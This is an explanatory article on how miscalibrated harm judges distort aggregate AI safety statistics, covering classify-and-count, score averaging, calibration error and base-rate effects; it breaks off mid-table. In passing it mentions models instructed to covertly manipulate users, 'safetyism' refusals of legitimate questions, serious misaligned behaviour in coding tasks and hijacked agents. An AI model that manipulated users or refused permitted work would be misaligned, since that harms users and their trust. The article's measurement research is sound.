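# How miscalibrated harm judges distort aggregate safety statistics

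## How a harm rate is computed from a judge's scores

A harm rate is the share of a set of items, such as chatbot answers or social media posts, that are harmful under a stated definition. AI companies publish harm rates for the models they release, and researchers use them to compare models and to measure how well attacks on models work. Online platforms use them to measure how much forbidden material their users see. People can't feasibly read hundreds of thousands of conversations for each rate, so they usually use a *judge*, which is a language model or trained classifier that decides whether each item is harmful. The published rate is computed by counting or averaging the judge's outputs. Errors by the judge can therefore distort the rate, by a factor of ten or more when the harm is rare.

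### From conversation to published number

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, misbehaved in everyday ChatGPT use. They work at OpenAI and had access to the company's traffic, so their example is unusually complete.

The first step was to choose a population: ChatGPT conversations held 7 to 21 days after the model's release by users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. This population excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, business accounts, API traffic and the coding product Codex. For technical reasons, it also excluded every conversation with a file attached. These choices affect the harm rate. If someone switches to a temporary chat before asking for something embarrassing, that conversation is left out, and no later step can recover it.

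They drew about 700,000 items from this population. The judge, another OpenAI model called GPT-5 Thinking, used a fixed written prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and labelled only the last assistant turn of each conversation. For each category, they divided the number of flagged items, K, by the number sampled, N, and published the result as a rate per 100,000 assistant turns. The rates for answers that broke the rules were 3.7 for self-harm, 63.4 for harassment and 110.2 for sexual content.

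A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means that the judge flagged about 26 of the 700,000 sampled turns for self-harm. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 27,000 would produce the same rate even if none of the turns were harmful. Williams and colleagues note that their rates describe the outputs of a fixed measurement procedure, which they had validated but which "may be imperfect". OpenAI published similar estimates before release in the system card for the same model. Those estimates describe the model without the other safety layers around it, so the company expected the true production rates to be lower.

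### Which rate, and of what

This procedure produces three kinds of statistic. An *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of adversarial attempts, or of tested behaviours, for which the judge finds a harmful answer. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), for example, reports an ASR of 35.0% for one version of the model Mistral-Large on 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. A *misbehaviour rate*, like the GPT-5.4 figures, is the share of a deployed chatbot's answers or conversations that the judge flags. An *exposure rate* is the share of user views on a platform that went to content violating a policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes computing this rate every day at Pinterest.

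Harm rates use different denominators, so they measure different things. Pinterest weights each item by its views. If item j had C_j views on a given day, and Y_j is 1 when the item violates the policy and 0 when it does not, the rate is the sum of C_j × Y_j divided by the sum of C_j, so a violating post with no views does not affect it. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbot platforms, reports the share of conversations that contain at least one toxic reply. That share was 3.0% or 5.8%, depending on which toxicity detector was used.

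Comparisons between models can use the same kind of count. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model did in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### Two estimates and a human alternative

Some judges return only yes or no. Others return a *judge score*, S, between 0 and 1, which people often read as the probability that the item is harmful. There are two obvious ways to turn n scores into a rate.

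*Classify and count* sets a threshold t and reports the share of items that reach it:

estimated rate = (number of items with S ≥ t) / n

The *sum of scores* skips the threshold and reports the average:

estimated rate = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

Machine-learning papers such as *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) call this second estimate, the average of the judge's scores, "probabilistic classify and count". Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Classify and count gives a harm rate of one in three with a threshold of 0.5, and two in three with a threshold of 0.3. The average score gives a rate of 0.5 and needs no threshold, but it assumes the scores are accurate probabilities. When a judge returns only 0 or 1, the two estimates are the same.

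Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe reporting the share of answers that a language-model judge accepts as common practice. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, call both estimates naive because a score of 0.8 may never have been meant as a probability of 80%, and because the classifier may have been trained on data that differs from the data under study. For example, researchers have applied Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, to posts on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

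The alternative is to have people label a random sample without using a judge. This works well for common harms, but rarer ones need far more labels. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, calculated that an estimate of 40% with a margin of 10 points either way takes about 100 labels, while an estimate of 4% with a margin of 1 point takes about 1,500. In both cases the margin is a quarter of the estimate. Keeping that ratio for a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would take roughly 1.7 million human labels. Judges can also reduce costs and delays. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling by language model at Pinterest cut costs more than tenfold and delay about fifteenfold compared with human review alone.

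### Errors on single items

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Four counts describe its record. The invented counts below are for a judge that reviewed 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, r, is the share of harmful items that the judge flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 20 of 900, or 2.2%. Many authors prefer *specificity*, which is 1 − f. The difference r − f, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates the two groups. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless items at the same rate. Readers comparing papers have to check which class each treats as positive. Lee and colleagues treat "correct"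 answers as positive, and if a safety benchmark treats "safe" answers as positive, the sensitivity it reports is the specificity defined here.

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Here it is 80 of 100, which matches the 80% sensitivity only by coincidence. Sensitivity and the false positive rate each describe one row of the table, so they can stay the same when harm becomes rarer, but precision falls because it depends on both rows. If the same judge, with the same r and f, scores 1,000 answers of which only 10 are harmful, it flags 8 of those 10 and 22 of the 990 harmless ones, and precision drops from 80% to 27%. Precision measured on a test set where half the items are harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic.

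### Calibration

The measures so far apply to flags, but the central idea for scores is calibration. A judge's *calibration curve*, c(s), is the true share of harmful items among those with score s. The judge is *calibrated* when c(s) = s at every score, so that 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful and 10% of the items scored 0.1 are. Wu and Resnick describe a simple way to estimate the curve. People label a sample of items, the analyst sorts the sample into bins by score, and the harmful share in each bin serves as the estimate of c(s) for scores in that bin.

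In an example with ten answers, the judge scores five of them 0.8 and the other five 0.2. Human readers find three harmful answers in the first group and none in the second. The estimated curve is therefore c(0.8) = 0.6 and c(0.2) = 0, so both of the judge's scores are too high. Ten answers are far too few for estimating a curve, but they keep the arithmetic short.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average absolute gap between score and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of items:

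ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0| = 0.2

The *Brier score* works item by item. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

Brier = (3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16

Averaging the scores for these ten answers gives a harm rate of 0.5, but the true rate is 0.3. This error of 0.2 equals the ECE because the judge scores too high in both groups. If two of the answers scored 0.2 were also harmful, the judge would score too low in that group and still too high in the other. The ECE would still be 0.2, but the true rate would be 0.5, the same as the estimate.

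On any given set of items, the error in a harm rate estimated from the sum of scores can be no larger than the ECE, and it equals the ECE only when all the gaps have the same sign. A published ECE therefore limits the size of the error but doesn't show its direction. For rare harms, even a small ECE allows a large relative error. If the harm rate is 0.1%, an ECE of 0.02 allows an error of up to twenty times that rate.

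### Ranking, single verdicts and totals

Papers report many measures of how good a judge is, and readers can easily assume that a good result on one implies a good result on another. It helps to distinguish three abilities.

Ranking means giving harmful items higher scores than harmless ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged but reduces the sum of the scores to a tenth.

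Accuracy measures how often a judge is right about individual items. The judge in the table classifies 960 of the 1,000 answers correctly. A judge that flags nothing would classify 900 correctly, and its harm rate would be zero.

A judge can get the total right while misclassifying individual answers. The judge in the table makes 40 mistakes, 20 in each direction, so they cancel out and the number of answers it flags, 100, equals the number that are harmful. Forman explained that an accurate classifier gives an accurate count, but so does a mediocre one if its false positives and misses happen to balance. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) points out that they balance only under particular test conditions. On the set with 10 harmful answers, the same judge is right 97.6% of the time, more often than before, but its count is three times the true number.

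In the ten-answer example, by contrast, a judge that scored every answer 0.3 would have an ECE of zero and an exactly correct total, but it could not distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. Its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the 0.16 of the judge whose total was off by 20 points. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a judge separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so ranking judges by Brier score may not put the one with the most accurate total first.

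### Estimating totals as a field of its own

Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago, because a screening test for a disease also has a sensitivity and a false positive rate. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. They gave a formula for adjusting it, now known as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

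Forman, then at Hewlett-Packard Labs, formulated the problem in machine learning to track quantities such as the monthly number of news articles about terrorism. Forman's 2005 paper presented "classify & count" as a method to beat. The experiments used 21 text-sorting tasks and varied the share of positive items in the test set from 5% to 95%. Even a classifier that scored well on standard tests misestimated the true share when the test set differed from the even split it was trained on. Forman derived an adjustment from the two-by-two table that is algebraically the same as Rogan and Gladen's, but did not cite their paper. Forman considered summing the scores no better than "classify & count", because a classifier's probabilities depend on how common the positive class is. Scores calibrated on one population are therefore miscalibrated on another where that share differs.

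Forman also explained why researchers had overlooked the issue. They usually draw their training and test sets from the same pool, so the share of positives doesn't change between them. A test set of 1,000 labelled items also gives 1,000 checks on a classifier but only one check on a count. Testing whether a method counts well requires many test sets with different true rates, which ordinary benchmarks don't provide.

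Machine-learning researchers mostly call this task *quantification* or "learning to quantify", while social scientists tend to call it *prevalence estimation*. Wu and Resnick treat the terms as equivalent and refer newcomers to Forman's 2008 survey. The case for a separate field, as *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) explains, is that developers usually tune a classifier to get individual items right, not to get the total right. The field has its own error measures, a shared competition, which *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) introduced, and, since 2023, an open-access textbook, *Learning to Quantify*, by Esuli, Fabris and colleagues. Researchers were late to apply its methods to language-model judges. When Lee and colleagues applied the 1978 correction to such judges, they observed that evaluations of this kind typically report the raw share with no confidence interval.

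## How judge errors add up in the total

The size and direction of the error in a measured harm rate depend on how common harm is. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, the judge flags about eleven in a thousand, so the measured harm rate is about eleven times the true rate. If three answers in ten are harmful, the same judge flags about 28% of answers, slightly below the true rate of 30%.

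### Counting flags

Classify and count gives the share of items that the judge flags, and those flags come from two groups. Harmful items make up a share θ of the population, and the judge flags a fraction r of them. Harmless items make up the other 1 − θ, and the judge flags a fraction f of those. Adding the two gives

flagged share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting the true rate and dividing by it gives the error as a proportion of the true rate:

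relative bias = f/θ − (1 − r + f)

Dobi and colleagues use the same expression for exposure rates at Pinterest. The first term, f/θ, comes from false flags, and it grows without limit as harm becomes rarer. The second term does not depend on the harm rate, and when f is small, it is close to 1 − r, the share of harmful items that the judge misses.

The judge above has r = 0.9 and f = 0.01. Given 100,000 answers of which 100 are harmful, it flags 90 of the harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It therefore flags 1,089 answers, or 1.09% of all answers, and only 8% of those flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other harm rates.

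| True harm rate | Flagged share | Flagged share ÷ true rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 1.04% | 21 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 10.9 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 1.9 | 48% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 30% | 27.7% | 0.92 | 97.5% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 0.91 | 98.9% |

The two kinds of error cancel when θ = f/(1 − r + f), which is about 9.1% for this judge. The judge overstates harm when the harm rate is below that and understates it when the rate is above. For the judge in the earlier two-by-two table, the errors cancelled because the harm rate in that example was 10%, the rate at which that formula holds for its r and f. An imperfect judge with a given r and f gets the total right at only one harm rate. This fits the description of classify and count as "rarely unbiased" in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023).

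The third column of the table equals the sensitivity, r, divided by the precision. This is useful because papers on rare events usually report precision but not the error in the total. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 9% overstates the harm rate tenfold.

Scoring more answers doesn't correct the judge's bias. If the judge scored 700,000 answers, as many as Williams and colleagues sampled from ChatGPT, the 95% confidence interval around 1.09% would run from 1.07% to 1.11%. The true rate of 0.1% would still lie far outside that interval, which accounts only for sampling error.

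The flagged share also can't fall below f if the judge flags harmful items more often than harmless ones. The judge in the example would flag at least 1% of items even for a model that never did anything wrong. OpenAI's figure for self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000, therefore means that its judge's false positive rate on that traffic was at most about the same, hundreds of times lower than the 1% in the example. The figure doesn't show how many of the flags were correct or how much self-harm content the judge missed.

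Misses become the main problem when false flags are so rare that f is small compared with the harm rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions, and estimated that it caught roughly 18% to 22% of the defects. With no false flags, the rate measured by such a judge would be about a fifth of the true rate. In one evaluation the judge flagged nothing, and a reader who sees only that zero "cannot bound the true rate at all without independent (human) data". Dobi and colleagues consider missed harm the smaller danger for rare violations because it can remove at most a share 1 − r of the true rate, but that share is 80% for a judge that catches one case in five.

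### Changes and comparisons

The formula for the flagged share is a straight line:

flagged share = f + (r − f)θ

The flagged share equals f when the true rate is zero and rises with the true rate at slope r − f, which is Youden's J. J is 0.89 in the example, so the flagged share changes by 89% as many percentage points as the true rate. If the true rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, a drop of 0.05 points, the flagged share drops by 0.0445 points.

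But people usually read changes as proportions, and the flagged share understates proportional changes when the harm is rare. When the harm halves, the flagged share falls only 4%, from 1.089% to 1.045%. A company that removed the harm completely would see its published rate fall by only 8%. Differences between models also look smaller than they are. If one model produces harmful answers at a rate of 0.1% and another at 1%, their published rates are 1.09% and 1.89%, so a tenfold difference looks smaller than twofold. The problem nearly disappears for common harms. When the true rate falls from 30% to 15%, the flagged share falls by 48%.

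As long as r and f stay the same, the distortion makes relative improvements look smaller. If OpenAI's judge made errors at the same rates on GPT-6 Astra and the earlier model, the rough halving of flags for serious misaligned behaviour means the true rate fell by at least about half, possibly much more.

This condition is hard to meet. In the example, if f rises from 1% to 1.1%, the flagged share rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is more than it would fall if all the harm disappeared. A slight change in how the new model phrases its harmless answers could raise f by that much, and the published trend would then go in the wrong direction.

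### Adding up scores

The sum of scores avoids the threshold but obeys an equation of the same form. Let m₁ be the average score of harmful items and m₀ the average score of harmless ones. Then

average score = m₁θ + m₀(1 − θ)

This is the earlier formula with m₁ in place of r and m₀ in place of f, so it has a break-even point and shrinks changes in the same way. An analyst who counts flags can raise the threshold to get fewer false flags, though more harmful items will be missed. But summing scores involves no threshold, so every harmless item adds its score to the total, however small, and for a rare harm nearly all items are harmless.

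Wu and Resnick show the effect by simulating four datasets of 20,000 items each, with known true labels. For the first two, they fixed the share of positive items at 20% and drew scores from separate distributions for positives and negatives. These distributions overlapped little for the "strong" classifier and a lot for the "weak" one. For the other two datasets, they drew the scores first and then assigned labels using a fixed calibration curve, which was steep for the strong classifier and nearly flat for the weak one.

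| Simulated classifier | True rate | Average raw score | Average calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, scores drawn from labels | 20.00% | 39.68% | 20.40% |
| Weak, scores drawn from labels | 20.00% | 35.36% | 19.71% |
| Strong, labels drawn from scores | 23.13% | 39.41% | 24.14% |
| Weak, labels drawn from scores | 31.22% | 39.45% | 31.25% |

In the first row, the raw scores give almost twice the true rate, although the classifier separates the two groups well. Wu and Resnick's distribution for negative items has an average of about 0.29. Negative items make up 80% of the data, so they contribute about 23 percentage points to the total, which is more than the true rate. The weak classifier's estimate is slightly closer to the true rate, but only because it gives positive items lower scores.

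For the last column, Wu and Resnick revealed the labels of up to 2,000 items, spread across the range of scores. They fitted a calibration curve to these labels, passed every score through the curve and averaged the results. All four estimates are within about one point of the truth, but the third's 95% interval, 23.55% to 24.67%, misses the true value of 23.13%. The better classifier gave a narrower interval in the first two datasets, about one point wide compared with three for the weak one. The simulation shows that raw scores can fail badly, but its scores are invented, so it doesn't show how often real judges' scores do.

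### What calibration error does and doesn't limit

The error in the sum of scores has a direct link to calibration. Its bias is the average score minus the true rate, E[S] − θ. Averaged over the whole population, the calibration curve c(S) gives θ. Therefore

bias = E[S] − θ = E[S − c(S)]

The bias is thus the average signed gap between score and true frequency. The population calibration error, E|S − c(S)|, averages the absolute values of these gaps, so the bias can never exceed it in size. Popordanoska, Bertels and colleagues (2021), in *On the relationship between calibrated predictors and unbiased volume estimation*, proved this for medical scans, where doctors estimate a tumour's volume by adding up a probability for each point of the image. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, proved the same bound for language models that judge whether answers are correct.

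The error can be as large as that bound allows, which for a rare harm can be many times the true rate. Suppose 0.1% of answers are harmful, and a judge gives every harmful answer a score of 1 and every harmless answer a score of 0.01. The judge ranks the answers perfectly, and its calibration error is just under 0.01, which looks excellent. But its average score is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. A judge that scored every answer 0 would have a calibration error of 0.001, about a tenth as large, yet its estimated harm rate would be zero.

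A wrong total proves that a judge is miscalibrated, but a miscalibrated judge can also give a correct total, as in the variation on the ten-answer example. Afrin and Shihab give a case in which the scores rank the items in reverse order. Half the items score 1/4 and half score 3/4, but three quarters of the low-scoring items are positive and only one quarter of the high-scoring ones are. The calibration error is 1/2, yet the total is exactly right because the errors in the two halves cancel.

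This kind of cancellation also happens in working systems. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial tool that estimates how many of a customer's records meet a criterion written in plain language. A fast classifier scores a sample of the records, a table fitted on past data turns each score into a probability, and the tool averages the probabilities. The study uses the verdicts of a slower language-model judge as the truth, so its figures measure how well the sum of scores reproduces that judge's counts, not whether people would agree with the judge.

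An early version of the table had a calibration error of only 0.0083 on 1.66 million record-criterion pairs. Its probabilities were too high in every band above the tool's cutoff. Below the cutoff, the tool assumed a probability of zero, but the judge accepted 0.42% of those records. Based on the figures published by Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues, the first error added about 7,900 matches and the second lost about 5,800. The errors partly offset each other, so the estimate was just over 1% above the true total of about 147,000.

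Customers ask about one criterion at a time, though, and at that level the errors did not cancel. The estimates were 2.26 times the true count for criteria that fewer than 1% of records met, and 0.90 times the true count for criteria that more than 20% met. As in the table for the 90% judge, the estimates were too high for rarely met criteria and too low for commonly met ones. Popordanoska and colleagues found the same pattern in all 18 models they tested, which tended to overestimate small tumours and strokes and to underestimate large ones.

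The equation for the average score may explain why the pattern keeps appearing. When a judge is calibrated on one population, its average score there equals that population's harm rate, which is the judge's break-even point. If harm is rarer in another population, but harmful and harmless items keep the same average scores, the true rate falls below the break-even point and the judge overstates it. A single calibration table for many criteria has the same weakness, because it fits the average criterion and most criteria are met more or less often than average.

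### False positive rates on published benchmarks

The running example uses a false positive rate of 1%. Published tests of language-model judges often report much higher rates, although those figures need careful reading.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well judges detect covert manipulation, such as hidden advertising, emotional pressure or false claims of expertise. They instructed two small language models to manipulate users in certain contexts and behave normally in others, and collected 400 responses for each of ten kinds of manipulation. About half of the responses were manipulative. When the researchers told the judges which kind to look for, the average false positive rates of ten judges ranged from 8% to 44%. When they gave only a general description of manipulation, the rates ranged from 3% to 90%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest rate but missed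 52% of the manipulative responses. Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and wrongly flagged 66% of the harmless ones. If one response in a thousand were manipulative and those error rates held, o3 would flag about 3% of all responses and Claude Opus 4 about 66%.

Srivastav and colleagues also calculated how precision changes as manipulation becomes rarer. On the balanced test set, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases of "safetyism", their category for refusals and moralising in response to legitimate questions. Its precision was 82% and its false positive rate was 24%. If only 5% of responses were of this kind, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%, and the judge would flag 28% of all responses. Given only the general description, the newer GPT-5.4 still had an average false positive rate of 10%, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, and it missed more manipulation. Some flags counted as false may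 be correct, since a response meant to show one kind of manipulation can contain another.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) reports more extreme figures. It tested 20 judges on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. On 465 conversations that a human annotator considered harmless, the false positive rate ranged from 3% for a small Qwen model to 90% (417 conversations) for Mistral Medium 3. GPT-5.4 flagged 26%, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 23% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%.

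These numbers shouldn't go straight into the formula, because ordinary harmless conversations would produce far fewer false flags than those in the benchmark. Ren and colleagues used six language models to screen 43,851 conversation snippets and kept only those that at least four of the six called unsafe. The harmless conversations in the benchmark had therefore already misled at least four models, often because the user and the chatbot were acting out a violent story. All six screening models were also among the 20 judges.

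Hard cases can still account for most of the measured harm rate when real harm is rare. Suppose 1% of harmless traffic resembled these conversations, and a judge flagged 26% of that share and no other harmless traffic. Its overall false positive rate would be 0.26%. If the true harm rate were 0.1%, false flags would be 2.6 times as common as real harm.

So f depends on both the judge and the harmless items it sees. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for software that detects AI agents hijacked by an attacker. One detector, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, 22% of runs in which an attack had failed and 39% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. Its AUC was 0.879, which is respectable for a ranking, but if one run in a thousand were hijacked, only 0.4% of the runs it flagged would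 be hijacked. If it did catch 80% of attacks, it would flag about 200 times as many runs as were hijacked.

### From a balanced benchmark to one in a thousand

Benchmarks for judges often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, because that is an efficient way to test whether a judge can tell them apart. Accuracy on such a benchmark is the average of r, the judge's sensitivity, and 1 − f, where f is its false positive rate, so a one-point change in either rate changes accuracy by the same amount. When one item in a thousand is harmful, there are 999 harmless items for each harmful one, so a one-point change in the false positive rate affects the total 999 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity.

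The three hypothetical judges below have the same accuracy on a benchmark where half the items are harmful, but the shares of items they flag differ a hundredfold when the true rate of harm is 0.1%.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Accuracy, half harmful | Flagged share, half harmful | Flagged share, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 94.5% | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| 90% | 1% | 94.5% | 45.5% | 1.09% |
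| 89% | 0.01% | 94.5% | 44.5% | 0.10% |

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for false citations, notes that if 2% of citations were bad, 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. It adds that a benchmark's ranking of tools stays valid at any base rate, even though their precision changes. This is true of rankings by precision, which depend only on the ratio of r to f, but not of rankings by the error in the total. The judge in the last row of the table gives the worst total on the benchmark and an almost perfect one for the rare harm.

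A judge that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced benchmark can still greatly overestimate the rate of harm in a population where harm is rare. Suppose such a judge gives harmful items an average score of 0.9 and harmless ones 0.1. Its overall average then matches the true harm rate only when half the items are harmful. If the two averages stay the same in a population where 0.1% of items are harmful, the overall average is 10.1%, about 100 times the true rate.

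A benchmark that reports r and f separately allows a better forecast than one that reports only accuracy, but it is usually too small to estimate f precisely. In the tests by Srivastav and colleagues, GPT-4.1 flagged every manipulative response that falsely claimed social consensus and none of about 200 harmless responses. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues use a standard rule for samples that contain none of the cases being looked for, and it also applies to false flags. If a judge flags none of n harmless items, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.3/n, because only a higher rate would make that result less than 10% likely. For 200 items, that is roughly 1.1%. A judge with a perfect benchmark score could therefore still turn a true rate of 0.1% into a published rate of 1.2%.

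If 0.1% of answers are truly harmful, a judge needs a false positive rate below one in 10,000 to keep false flags under a tenth of the true rate. By the same rule, showing that its rate is that low takes about 23,000 harmless items with no false flags. Those items also have to come from the traffic the published rate describes, because a judge may make no errors on easy harmless answers but still make many on the harmless answers real users get.

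## Where judge scores come from and how well calibrated they are

Researchers have to extract a harm score from a language model, and different methods can give different scores for the same answer. Most judges that researchers have tested are overconfident, and the usual remedy can make an estimated harm rate less accurate when harm is rare.

### Extracting a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a number, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers can word a prompt so that the judge's next token is its verdict, and then read the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave judges two options: (A) flag the content, or (B) do not flag it. The score is

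S = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

The division is necessary because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't verdicts. If A has a probability of 0.06 and B has 0.54, the other tokens share the remaining 0.40, and the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.1.

Guard models are language models trained to screen prompts and answers for harm. Their verdict is usually one of a fixed pair of words, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or "yes" and "no". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, computed their scores in the same way, starting from the logits z:

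S = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

A simpler method is to ask the judge how sure it is. Hu asked for a confidence from 1 to 10 with each verdict, and *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) asked for one from 0 to 100. Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected ten answers per question from a model set to vary its output. The majority answer was the verdict, and its share of the ten was the confidence.

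The method often depends on what the model's vendor allows. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities, and Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five tokens, down from 20. People who use the strongest commercial models as judges therefore often have to rely on stated confidence or repeated answers.

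Some judges return a number that isn't meant as a probability. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes judge prompts that ask for a rating on five levels or from 1 to 10. On one such scale, 1 means a refusal or an irrelevant answer, and 10 means an answer that fully carries out a harmful request. A rating of 5 describes how fully the answer carries out the request, so dividing it by ten doesn't give a 50% chance of harm.

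Even a score that is a real probability may not be the probability that an answer is harmful. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to predict whether an unfinished answer would turn out harmful. For each partial answer, they generated 16 continuations, had another model judge them, and used the share judged harmful as the training target. The guard's score can therefore be well calibrated against that model's verdicts without matching what people would consider harmful.

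### Confidence in a verdict and probability of harm

When a judge is 95% confident that an answer is harmless, its score should be 5%, because the scores are summed as probabilities of harm. Judges often report 95% instead, even when the prompt specifies the probability of harm.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six open-weight judges, which are models that anyone can download. The judges reviewed the work of AI agents in a simulated hospital records system, including 416 runs into which Ghafouri had inserted an error. The prompt asked for the probability of an unsafe action, but many judges gave a high number alongside a verdict of "safe". Ghafouri therefore adjusted the scores to match the verdicts before measuring calibration. Without such an adjustment, a judge that correctly passed 1,000 harmless answers with 95% confidence would produce a harm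 rate of 95%. With the adjustment, the rate would still be 5%, because the judge was only 95% confident in each verdict.

The same distinction applies to the expected calibration error (ECE). Hu, Liu and colleagues, and Tian and colleagues all compare a judge's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. With two possible verdicts, that confidence is the larger of S and 1 − S. Items scored 0.9 and items scored 0.1 therefore both count as 90% confident, and errors in the two groups can cancel.

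Suppose a judge scores half of its items 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and that 80% of the first half are harmful and none of the second half are. The judge is right about 80% of the first half and all of the second, or 90% overall. Its confidence is also 90%, so the ECE of its confidence is zero. But its average score is 0.5, while the true harm rate is 0.4. The earlier rule that the error in a sum of scores can't exceed the ECE holds only when the ECE is computed on the probability of harm. Most of the published figures below therefore don't limit the error in a harm rate.

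### Ten judges on the same items

Hu's *Safety-Flag* reports false flags, misses and calibration for general-purpose models and guards on the same items. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, about 1,400 in all, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The benchmarks cover harmful chatbot answers, adversarial prompts, offensive dialogue, hostile statements about social groups, immoral actions, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Six general-purpose open-weight models judged every item.

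| Model | False positive rate | Harmful items missed | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.189 |

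Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including one about how hard and freeing it was for the writer to come out to their parents. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items, including a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. At these rates, classify and count would estimate the share of harmful items at about 89% with Llama and 28% with OLMo, although the true share was about half.

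The ECE doesn't show this difference, since OLMo's is practically the same as that of Qwen2.5-32B, which missed only 9% of the harmful items. Hu also computed the ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 0.310 and 0.063. These figures show which way a judge errs, but they reflect more than calibration. If a calibrated judge scores ten items 0.8 and two turn out harmless, it was 80% confident and wrong about both, so it would look badly miscalibrated on harmless items alone.

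The results also varied greatly between benchmarks. OLMo's ECE was 0.039 on one and 0.446 on another, where it missed 94% of the harmful items. Llama flagged every harmless item in the benchmark of moral judgments as harmful. A judge's average across benchmarks is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on a particular kind of content.

Stated confidence was better calibrated (lower ECE) than token probabilities for all six models. But a judge's least confident verdicts were more often wrong when confidence was measured by token probabilities, so someone choosing which items to send to a human reviewer might prefer token probabilities.

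Hu also tested four guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out moral judgments because guards aren't built for them.

| Judge | False positive rate | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
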